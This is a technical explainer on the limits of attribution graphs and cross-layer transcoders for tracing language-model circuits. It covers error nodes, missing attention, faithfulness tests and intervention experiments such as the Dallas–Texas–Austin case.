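The scores also count every feature as explained, even if nobody can say what it represents. Ameisen and colleagues call this another major source of error, because their labels are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. A graph whose features were all mislabelled could still have a replacement score of 1.

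Both scores also leave out the computation of attention patterns. For example, a small transformer with attention layers but no MLPs can repeat a name from earlier in a text. It has no MLPs for a transcoder to imitate, so its graph would contain no error nodes and both scores would be 1.00. Yet the graph would not explain why the model attended to the right name. A low score is therefore a useful warning that much of a graph rests on unexplained inputs, but a high score can't show that the graph includes the important step.

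### When error nodes hide the answer

In one of the failed analyses that Ameisen and colleagues publish, a user asks Haiku for an office macro that would find and steal passwords. Some of the letters in the request are scrambled, and the capitals are placed irregularly. Haiku refuses. In the graph, features related to refusal are active just before the answer begins, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not find out how Haiku had recognised the request as harmful.

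They consider the result unsurprising because the prompt looks very different from typical text, and the transcoder probably predicts the model's activity badly on it. A good average score on ordinary passages therefore offers little reassurance about strange prompts, which especially interest people who investigate jailbreaks. Separate scores for different categories of prompt, including misspelled, encoded and adversarial ones, would help.

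Some readable graphs contain large error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues say they found interesting mechanisms despite them. This is a fair reply to the claim that error nodes invalidate every graph, since a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" can be real even if other paths are missing. Error nodes are a bigger problem for claims about what a model did not do. If half of the influence in a graph comes from nodes that nobody can interpret, the absence of a feature for some hidden motive is weak evidence against that motive.

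### Missing attention

The "Aunt Sally" example is the simplest case of missing attention. The graph traces the second "Sally" to the first but doesn't show why the model attended to the first. Ameisen and colleagues call this a kind of regression, because earlier methods could explain the behaviour. They found that the same limitation made their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

In a harder case, a user asks in what year World War II ended and offers three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three "correct answer" features by hand and showed through interventions that these were crucial, but still had to guess at much of the mechanism.

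The extension by Kamath and colleagues addresses this problem. An attention head is one of several units in an attention layer, each with its own attention pattern. To decide how strongly one position attends to another, a head computes a score from the residual streams at both positions. If each residual stream is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms with biases and errors

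Here aᵢ is the activity of feature i at the position that attends, and bⱼ is the activity of feature j at the position it attends to. The vectors uᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of those features in the residual stream, and W contains the head's weights. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend to a position. With 200 active features at each position, one head has 40,000 feature pairs for one pair of positions, so researchers still have to select among them.

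For "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attend to names, especially the names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match on the first "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts. Other heads had earlier carried the information that "Sally" followed "Aunt", by matching features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". How the model uses the order of names in the text remains open.

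In the World War II question, the relevant heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues changed Haiku's answer by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option. The graph suggests that the features arise by combining information about 1945 with information about the end of the war, but error nodes hide the inputs from the question. The new method therefore explained why Haiku chose the option with these features, but only part of how the features arose.

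The graph for one of the published successes also left out the role of attention. When Haiku gives the opposite of "petit", the original graph has edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but doesn't show why one leads to the other. The first papers suggested that certain attention heads reverse the meaning, but could not confirm it. Kamath and colleagues traced the edges to a limited set of heads, whose attention depends partly on features for "opposite". When they suppressed those features, Haiku began to offer synonyms of "petit".

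They also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow and, in a second version, whether it is red. The features on "banana" that led to "yes" and to "no" differed somewhat, but not in a way that explained the two answers. The attention heads differed more clearly, with some attending to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it does not. A graph that sums all heads into one edge hides this difference, however low its reconstruction error is.

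The extension also has drawbacks. Information can pass between two distant layers through a huge number of sequences of heads, so Kamath and colleagues need features at every layer to keep each step short. They get these features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream at each layer. An SAE is a network that rebuilds its input from a small number of active features. They tried two alternatives that kept transcoders or similar components, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. With SAEs, however, the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, and the resulting explanations may hold only very close to the prompt studied.

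The method also explains attention scores better than it explains attention patterns. Positions compete for attention, so a head may attend to "Sally" because other positions scored low. The negative terms are in the data, but researchers have to find the important ones by hand.

Open-source tools were slower to cover attention. The November 2025 paper on the *circuit-tracer* library still lists features relevant to attention among the things transcoder graphs often miss. In February 2026, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field lacked tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. They proposed splitting the space in which attention heads compare positions into a few components that people can interpret.

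### Inactive features

An ordinary attribution graph contains only features that were active on the prompt. This keeps the graph manageable, since only a tiny fraction of a CLT's features are active at once. But a model's behaviour can also depend on a feature that something else has switched off. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because features for familiar names have suppressed its default "can't answer" features. The graph leaves out that suppression.

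Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 0.8. The question contributes +2.0 and the familiar name contributes −1.9, so the total is 0.1 and the feature stays inactive. Neither contribution appears in the graph, although without the familiar name's contribution the feature would activate at a strength of 2.0 and might turn an answer into a refusal. The replacement and completeness scores don't reflect the omission, because a feature that is not in the graph has no inputs to explain.

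Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looked at features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This works, but researchers must guess which comparison will be informative, and part of the appeal of circuit tracing is that it needs no such guesses. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest searching for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed.

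Lindsey and colleagues still listed the problem as an open question in their joint review later in 2025. They note that a graph explains why a model behaved one way, but not why it did not behave another way. The *circuit-tracer* library partly helps because it can trace the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens, which can show what favoured "Austin" over "Dallas". The resulting graph still contains only active features, so an inactive "can't answer" feature would not appear.

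### What newer transcoders have changed

Later work has produced higher scores on small open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. An example graph for the opposite of "large" has a replacement score of 0.77, well above the 0.61 of the "telephone" graph. The transcoders explain roughly 70–80% of the variance in what they reconstruct, which is no better than Anthropic's 2025 CLTs. The models, prompts and numbers of active features all differ, so the higher replacement score does not show that the newer graphs leave less out.

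The joint review compared designs more directly, mostly on GPT-2. CLTs again did better than single-layer transcoders, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters. One alternative that needs less compute adds a linear connection from the transcoder's input to its output. This lowered the reconstruction error but generally did not raise the replacement score on GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the connection passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama, adding the connection helped somewhat, but less than using a CLT.

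They also trained a transcoder further to bring the whole replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20. Reconstruction error stayed almost the same, and the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can therefore match the original's output more closely without giving more complete graphs, which is a good reason to report all three measures.

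The scores can also depend on how pruned features are counted. When Lindsey and colleagues remove a feature, they add its contribution to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. If two features merged into the same error node contribute +0.5 and −0.5 to a target, they cancel and add nothing to the unexplained input, whereas counting their absolute values separately would add 1.0. Comparing scores between papers therefore requires the same scoring procedure as well as the same prompts.

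For long conversations, the size of the graphs is as much a problem as the errors in them. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) train SAEs on the average internal state over a whole turn of a conversation. They estimate that this would reduce the number of candidate nodes in a 10-turn, 250-token conversation, traced at four layers, from 128,000 to about 5,000. In one 14-turn conversation, a model went from refusing to producing repetitive nonsense, and they traced the nonsense back to features for jailbreaks and nuclear weapons. With single-token features, the path led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which had no sensible connection to the outcome.

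Averaging discards the detail of individual tokens. The new SAEs reconstruct the average state of a turn with an error of 0.097, where predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1. When Der and colleagues applied the same SAEs to single tokens, the error was 1.799, worse than predicting zero. The graphs may suit questions about the topic or tone of a whole answer, but they can't replace a token-level graph for questions like how Haiku adds 36 and 59.

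Another option is to trace circuits directly through a model's neurons, without a transcoder, as in 2026 work by Arora and colleagues that Der and colleagues cite. Since the output of an MLP is an exact sum of its neurons' contributions, a graph that includes all of them needs no error nodes for reconstruction. However, this approach brings back the problem of polysemantic neurons, which features were meant to solve. In the 2025 evaluation, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons after setting weak neuron activity to zero, and both types of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons on reconstruction and interpretability.

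## Whether the explanation holds for the original model

Even a graph without error nodes could misdescribe the original model, because its edges describe the local replacement model, which may reach the same answer by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee mechanistic faithfulness, so they test for it after training.

### Why matching activations is not enough

The local replacement model's exact match with the original model is not evidence of faithfulness, because the error terms guarantee this match whatever the features are. If an MLP outputs 3.0 in some coordinate and a useless transcoder outputs −5.0, the error node adds 8.0, and the later layers receive the same 3.0 as in the original.

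The replacement and completeness scores would be low for the useless transcoder, because error nodes would dominate its graphs, but they would not detect a transcoder that reconstructs the MLP accurately by a different method. Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original, and might fail badly on unusual inputs. They did not train their CLTs explicitly for faithfulness. They also concede that a CLT may sometimes take an unfaithful shortcut, replacing part of an MLP's computation with a linear approximation that is often correct.

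Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen in a very small network. Chris Olah is one of the authors of the methods paper, and he describes the note as preliminary. The original network takes a list of numbers and replaces each with its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it found the two ReLU units for each number. He then repeated one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, until it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder then learned a feature for that list, although the original network processes it like any other. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one feature can replace three.

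For example, suppose the new feature writes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. For (0.5, 1, 1) the original network gives (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature on its own gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A graph for the repeated list would connect each of the three inputs to all three outputs, even though each output in the original network depends only on its own input.

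Language models memorise some passages, and a feature for a memorised passage would be faithful to the model. But a transcoder may also memorise passages that the model did not, and its reconstruction error would not show the difference.

Olah also gives a reason to think the problem has limits. Many algorithms can sort a list, but two that have the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. A transcoder likewise has to match the original model after each layer, not just at the end. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar point about their CLTs, and hope that training on varied text also helps.

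Olah suggests training transcoders to match the MLP's Jacobian as a possible remedy. The Jacobian is a table showing how much a small change in each input changes each output. For the repeated list, the original model's table has a 1 for each input's effect on its own output and 0 elsewhere, while the memorised feature's table has a 1 in all nine places. Penalising the difference removed the memorised feature in the toy network but left some other features slightly distorted. Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model, because superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that a good explanation should ignore.

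### How cross-layer features can skip steps

The step-by-step argument is weaker for CLTs than for single-layer transcoders. A CLT has to reproduce the output of every MLP, but its first-layer features can write directly to the tenth layer's output. It therefore doesn't have to compute a later MLP's output from an earlier one's, even if the original model does.

Ameisen and colleagues compare two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In the graph made with single-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other from layer to layer. The graph made with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shows none of this. Its Copenhagen features are in the first layer and take their input there, so Denmark features in later layers can't strengthen them.

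If someone removed the Denmark features halfway through the model, the single-layer graph implies that the later Copenhagen signal would weaken too, whereas the CLT graph implies that the first-layer Copenhagen features would keep contributing as before. Ameisen and colleagues say the CLT is unfaithful here to the extent that the original model contains the same loop. The single-layer graph can't establish whether it does, because that graph also describes an imitation of the model.

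Collapsing a chain also has advantages. With single-layer transcoders, one missing feature can break the chain and stop a researcher from tracing it further back. Some chains may also do little more than amplify a signal that is already present. In many models, the numbers in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks older information relative to newer information, so the model has to keep amplifying information that later layers use. A graph loses little by leaving out pure amplification. But if Denmark features help to sustain the Copenhagen signal, the collapsed graph omits an interaction between two concepts.

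*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a forum post from a one-week research sprint, argues that this is a systematic problem because training rewards CLTs for skipping steps. The 2026 programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists a paper with the same title and argument.

The researchers built a two-layer network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 or −1, and it computes whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

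e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

The researchers then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table, four of them for the four inputs on which the answer is "true". A graph from this CLT would run straight from the inputs to i, although in the real network i depends entirely on e, f, g and h. Single-layer transcoders recovered both steps.

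A reader of the post asked for an input on which the CLT and the original would disagree. One is easy to find for a simplified shortcut with four features, the first of which is ReLU((a − b) + (c − d) − 3), while the other three reverse the sign of one or both brackets. The shortcut's value for i is the sum of the four:

| Test | Original network | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 normal inputs | correct | correct |
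| a = 1.5, b = −1.5, c = d = 1 | i = 1 | i = 0 |
| a = c = 1, b = d = −1, with e, f, g and h blocked from reaching the second layer | i = 0 | i = 1 |

An unusual input or an intervention between the layers immediately distinguishes the two, which no amount of testing on normal inputs could do.

The sparsity penalty biases the CLT toward the shortcut. Each feature has a separate output vector for every layer it writes to, and the penalty depends on the length of these vectors joined into one. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length √9 = 3. Nine separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 9. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature writes to many layers than when new features activate along the way, even if the original model computes something new at each layer.

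### Evidence from real language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a large language model, so the researchers looked for indirect signs of the same bias. They trained a CLT on GPT-2 and found that its first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Single-layer transcoders trained similarly had about the same number in every layer. On several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B, nearly all direct contributions to the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while in single-layer graphs they were spread fairly evenly across layers.

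These patterns fit the theory, but they would also appear if CLTs worked as intended. A CLT is meant to represent a signal that persists through the model just once, at the layer where the signal first appears, and this moves activity towards the early layers. The post acknowledges that a persistent feature can look the same as a shortcut.

In its case study of the MIT software licence, Gemma-2-2B continues the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell", as in the licence. In the graph from single-layer transcoders, one group of features promotes forms of the word "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs. The second group is not specific to licences. It was active at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and in none of 20 controls. Reversing it with a steering factor of −0.7 changed "sell" to "selling", and the same intervention had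 a similar effect on an invented licence.

The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT graph, where the main features connected almost directly to the input tokens. Someone reading that graph would conclude that Gemma had memorised the sentence. The single-layer graph suggests instead that Gemma relies heavily on general grammar and partly on memorisation. The steering results favour this second account because they show that a general verb feature can affect the original model's answer. But the researchers admit that they don't know which graph is right, and that the single-layer transcoders may have introduced structure the model lacks. One reader objected that the case might only show a CLT missing one feature, and the researchers agreed that they needed more cases.

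The post's preferred remedy is to penalize the sum of the lengths of a feature's output vectors, so the penalty for writing to nine layers would be 9 instead of 3. A reader who had tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in the distribution of active features across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would also reduce the compute needed for training, but would still allow shortcuts within that range.

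### Comparing the two models under perturbation

If two models work in the same way, they should respond in the same way to the same disturbance. Ameisen and colleagues used this idea to test the whole local replacement model of their 18-layer model. With attention frozen in both models, they made the same change to each one's internal state at a single token position and compared the effects at each later layer. Some changes altered an earlier feature, some pushed the state in the direction that a feature responds to, and others pushed it in a random direction.

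They measured agreement with cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of the two effects (1 means identical directions, 0 means unrelated ones), and normalised error, which also accounts for their size. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. A more detailed breakdown for the largest CLT shows a similarity of around 60–80%, depending on the layer and the type of change.

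A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If k is the size of the predicted effect divided by the size of the real one, and the error is relative to the squared size of the real effect, then

normalised error = 1 + k² − 2k × cosine similarity

With k = 1 and a similarity of 0.8, the error is 0.4. The two reported averages are therefore consistent with a replacement model that gets the size of effects one layer away about right and their direction roughly right.

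The agreement gets worse with every further layer. Ameisen and colleagues describe the decline as gradual for direction and potentially "catastrophic" for size. Under the formula, errors in size can grow even if the direction gets no worse. If the similarity stayed at 0.8 but the predicted effect were three times too large, the error would be 1 + 9 − 4.8 = 5.2, compared with 1 for predicting no effect at all.

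They suspect that normalisation causes much of the error in size. The original model rescales its state before each layer, so a disturbance that enlarges the state also increases the number the model divides it by. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number, so it doesn't dampen the disturbance in this way. This would explain why the direction of an effect can still be informative when its size is far off.

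On this test, larger CLTs predicted direction slightly less accurately than smaller ones, and their predictions of size deteriorated more over several layers. Yet larger CLTs reconstruct the MLPs more accurately and have higher replacement scores, so choosing CLTs by those measures alone would favor the ones that did slightly worse under perturbation.

Single-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. Their normalised error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest ones it then grew slightly faster. The test therefore gives little support to the idea that single-layer graphs are generally more faithful. It also does not refute the skipping argument, because an average over many perturbations could hide a few missing steps that matter a great deal for a particular answer.

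Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem to conflict with the success of their targeted interventions, and they suspect several causes. The test covers a wide range of disturbances, including some that push the model into states it would rarely enter on its own. The case studies mostly check whether a large change to a group of features moves the output in the expected direction, which is much easier to predict. The researchers conclude that their circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level", with a lot of room for improvement.

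### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that even an accurate attribution graph is not a full explanation. They make this criticism of their own graphs, which they build by decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations. An attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another on a particular input. A computational graph would also contain the function that computes one node from the other, so someone could run it and get the output without the original model.

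Two simple functions illustrate the difference:

y = x₁ × x₂

y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4

When x₁ and x₂ are both 2, both functions give 4. Their sensitivity to each input is also the same, so a common attribution method, which multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it, assigns 4 to each input in both cases, and the arrows from the inputs would be identical. But when x₁ and x₂ are both 4, the first function gives 16 and the second gives 12.

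Graphs from a CLT are closer to a computational graph than this example suggests. A researcher can divide an edge by the activity of its source to get a weight, then use the weights and thresholds to recalculate the active features, as in the "say Austin" example. But this recalculates the local replacement model for a single prompt. A new prompt has new attention patterns, normalisation factors and errors, and a researcher has to run the original model to get them.

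Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that transcoders have many more units than the MLPs they replace, and often different types of unit. Transcoders can therefore carry out computations that the original architecture could not, and researchers need some idea of what the model is doing before they can choose a suitable one. This would be a bigger problem for someone who wants to reverse-engineer a model completely than for someone who wants to know which information reached the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues still consider attribution graphs useful as a basic picture of how information flows.

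### Several circuits for one behaviour

Many of these objections stem from a problem that statisticians call non-identifiability. If several mechanisms fit all the available data equally well, we cannot tell from the data which one is real. The hand-built network and its shortcut are a simple example, since both circuits fit all 16 inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version. For every training example, someone invents a separate component that produces exactly the model's output on that example, and treats all the other components as unused. They could do this without looking inside the model. The resulting decomposition is a giant lookup table and would fail on any new example.

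Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, see this as a general weakness of explaining models after training. They cite Méloux and colleagues for the view that such explanations do not uniquely identify what they are meant to measure. They also cite findings that equally accurate models can yield contradictory explanations of the same input, and that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points learn different features. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds models trained to be interpretable, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

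Two equally accurate models may work differently, in which case their explanations should differ. The findings on autoencoders are more relevant here because they concern different descriptions of one model. But circuit tracing uses the model's internal activity at every layer as well as its answers, which rules out many alternative descriptions, and interventions can rule out more. Non-identifiability is therefore a strong objection to an explanation supported only by matching outputs, but a weaker one if the explanation has passed specific tests inside the model.

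How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what people want from an explanation. In the discussion of the forum post on CLTs, one reader said he cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on new kinds of input. One of the researchers replied that two models could multiply any two numbers correctly with different circuits, one using repeated addition and the other the method taught in school. Either circuit is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a model will multiply correctly, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model had a hidden reason for its answer needs the circuit that the model used.

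### Readable circuits that are not faithful

Work on a different type of circuit suggests that a search for small explanations can easily go wrong. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with only a small fraction of nonzero weights, then pruned these weight-sparse models down to small circuits for narrow tasks, such as choosing between "he" and "she" after a name. The circuits were easy to read, and a replication on three tasks mostly confirmed that weight-sparse models give smaller circuits than ordinary models do. But further tests in the replication suggested that the circuits often did not match what the models were doing.

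One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so the method does respond to what the model has learned. However, finding a small circuit with high accuracy does not prove that the model uses that circuit.

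Another test used sentences about two people in which the correct pronoun referred to the first. All the sentences used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite gender. When both people had the same gender, one of the original models gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. The 100 pruning runs on that model differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Of these, 77 produced circuits that did well on the mixed pairs, but many of those circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender pairs.

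Individual nodes could also change their role. One node separated questions from statements in a pruned model but not in the original model. In another pruned model, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence, whereas in the original it focused on the name.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar weakness in one of their own graphs. They traced how a small language model closes an angle bracket, and pruned the graph to 14 parts that still predicted the bracket when all other parts were switched off. The prediction failed completely when an adversarial search could switch some of the pruned parts back on, fully or partly. Removing two of the 14 parts from the full model lowered the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.046, so the small graph had some value, but it was a very incomplete account of the computation.

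How faithful a circuit appears also depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the model, such as by setting the other parts to zero or to their average values. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* identifies six ways such experiments vary and finds that the scores of three published circuits are highly sensitive to these details.

Attribution graphs should be less vulnerable to this failure. Pruning a weight-sparse model involves searching for any set of nodes that gives the right answer, which leaves room for new mechanisms, whereas pruning an attribution graph only ranks existing nodes by influence and drops the weakest. But a CLT itself comes from a search for sparse features that reproduce the model's activity, so a shortcut may already be present before anyone computes a graph. Researchers could check for this with a test like the one with same-gender pairs.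 They would write down what a graph implies about a new kind of prompt, and then see whether the original model behaves that way.

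## What the intervention experiments confirm

Besides trying new prompts, researchers can test a graph by intervening in the original model. These interventions are the best evidence for circuit tracing because they measure effects in that model. However, the design of the experiments guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the results, and the changes researchers make are often far larger than any that occur when the model runs normally.

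### How constrained patching works

Researchers use constrained patching because changing a cross-layer feature separately at each layer can count its effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 adds 1.0 to some coordinate of layer 2's MLP output and 0.5 to the same coordinate in layer 3. To remove the feature, a researcher could subtract 1.0 at layer 2, let the model compute layer 3, and subtract 0.5 there. But layer 3's output depends partly on layer 2's, so the first subtraction might already lower it by 0.4. The total reduction at layer 3 would then be 0.9, although the feature accounts for only 0.5. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this double counting could become large over many layers.

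Constrained patching avoids it in four steps:

1. Run the original model normally and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and feature activity.
2. Choose a range of layers. The last layer in the range is called the intervention layer.
3. Multiply the feature's activity by the steering factor, and calculate how this changes what the feature writes to each layer in the range. Add those changes to the recorded MLP outputs.
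4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at the new values and let the later MLPs run normally, with attention patterns frozen.

In the example, a steering factor of 0 now lowers layer 3's output by exactly 0.5, and a factor of −1 lowers it by 1.0. The answer comes from the original model's later layers, although its frozen attention patterns can't change in response.

### Which results are automatic

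In the fictitious "say Austin" example, reversing the "Texas" feature switches "say Austin" off. If "say Austin" reads from the residual stream at the intervention layer, this result is certain. The researchers have fixed everything between the two features, so the only difference in the residual stream is the one they put there. When they measure "say Austin", they repeat the multiplication they used to calculate the edge. The result would be the same even if the model's own MLPs responded to "Texas" differently.

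Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct effects. If a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising a token's score, inhibiting A is almost certain to lower B, so the real test is whether C and the token's score also change. According to Lindsey and colleagues, effects after the intervention layer can differ from the graph because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm a direct effect, or because an indirect path in the graph does not exist in the original model.

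A longer intervention range includes more of what the feature writes but leaves fewer layers that can change in response, and a range that covered every layer would not test the model's response at all. If the range runs from layer 1 to layer 5, a change in a layer-3 feature cannot have its full effect, because the researchers have already fixed the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5.

This blocking can also make a test more precise. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features promote "DAG" mainly through features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of inhibiting "Analytics" to level off before the range reached layer 13 and then to shrink, because the later features can't react once the range includes them. This prediction holds only if the graph is right about the layer as well as the direction of the effect.

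Iterative patching recalculates the features inside the intervention range after each change. This captures indirect effects that constrained patching blocks, but it calculates them with the transcoder, and errors build up as the calculation is repeated, so it tests the original model less directly.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" with 98% probability. In the graph, the "Dallas" features, helped somewhat by the "state" features, activate a group of "Texas" features. The "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin" features. A shortcut edge also connects "Dallas" directly to "say Austin".

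Lindsey and colleagues first inhibited one group of features at a time, with a steering factor of −2. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". Inhibiting "capital" reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". These results fit the two branches in the graph, although some of the changes are direct effects and may be automatic.

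The changes in Haiku's answers are more informative. When the researchers inhibited "Dallas", Haiku gave other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. When they inhibited "say a capital", it gave answers that were not capitals. The "Dallas" branch therefore seems to supply the state, and the "say a capital" branch seems to supply the kind of answer. But the two-step path through "Texas" and the shortcut both start at "Dallas", so inhibiting "Dallas" cannot show whether Haiku uses "Texas" as a separate step.

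To test that, the researchers swapped "Texas" for "California", using features from a matching prompt about Oakland. They did the same with four other places, using a factor of −2 on "Texas" each time. Lindsey and colleagues report these results:

| Replacement for "Texas" | City in the matching prompt | Factor on the replacement | Haiku's top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
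| Georgia | Savannah | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

They suggest that the last three needed a larger factor because features for places other than US states may fit less naturally into this circuit.

The swaps are good evidence against several rival explanations:

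- Haiku might have memorised the sentence, or might use only the shortcut. But the prompt still contained "Dallas", and the researchers did not alter the "Dallas" features, so the answer should then have stayed "Austin".
- The "Texas" features might be a by-product of reading about Dallas that no later step uses. Replacing them would then have made no difference.
- The intervention might simply have damaged the model. Damage could explain the loss of "Austin", but not five answers that each match the inserted place.

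The labels could also be wrong, and the "California" features might represent "say Sacramento". The swap alone can't rule this out, because the features came from a prompt whose answer was Sacramento. The inhibition results are evidence against it, since Haiku stopped naming capitals when the researchers inhibited "say a capital" but not "Texas". A more direct test would be to insert the "California" features into a question about a state's largest city and see whether Haiku answered "Los Angeles".

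The swap also doesn't show how much of the normal answer depends on "Texas". Suppose the shortcut adds 3 to the score for "Austin" and the "Texas" path adds only 1, and that "California" at normal strength adds 1 to "Sacramento":

| Intervention | Score for "Austin" | Score for "Sacramento" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 |
| "Texas" × 0, "California" × 1 | 3 | 1 |
| "Texas" × −2, "California" × 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 |

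With the factors that Lindsey and colleagues used, "Sacramento" becomes the top output even though three quarters of the original score for "Austin" came from the shortcut that bypasses "Texas". Their experiments support the claim that a two-step path exists, but don't show that it is the main one. To measure the shortcut, researchers could inhibit "Dallas" while holding "Texas" at its normal activity. Any drop in the score for "Austin" would then come from paths that bypass "Texas".

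In a later experiment, reported in *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced questions about state capitals through the neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, without a transcoder. Their automated system sorted the neurons into 64 clusters and labelled each cluster. They then removed one cluster at a time by setting it to zero. On the Dallas prompt, removing a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", to 22.1%. Removing a cluster for capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Removing most other clusters had little effect.

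This shows that a similar division between the state and the kind of answer can appear without negative steering factors. But the "Dallas Texas" cluster combines the city with the state, so removing it can't distinguish the two-step path from the shortcut. "Austin" also remained the most likely answer, so other parts of the model still supported it.

### A check across many features

In the test on 20 prompts, which covered far more features than the case studies do, graph influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing features. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature across a range of three layers, starting at its own layer, and measured how much the activity of each later feature changed relative to its original value.

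The figure is an average of Spearman correlations. With n items and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. For example, suppose a graph ranks the influence of five features as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and their measured effects rank 2, 3, 1, 4, 5. The squared differences are 1, 1, 4, 0 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. At this level of agreement, the feature that the graph ranks third can have the largest effect.

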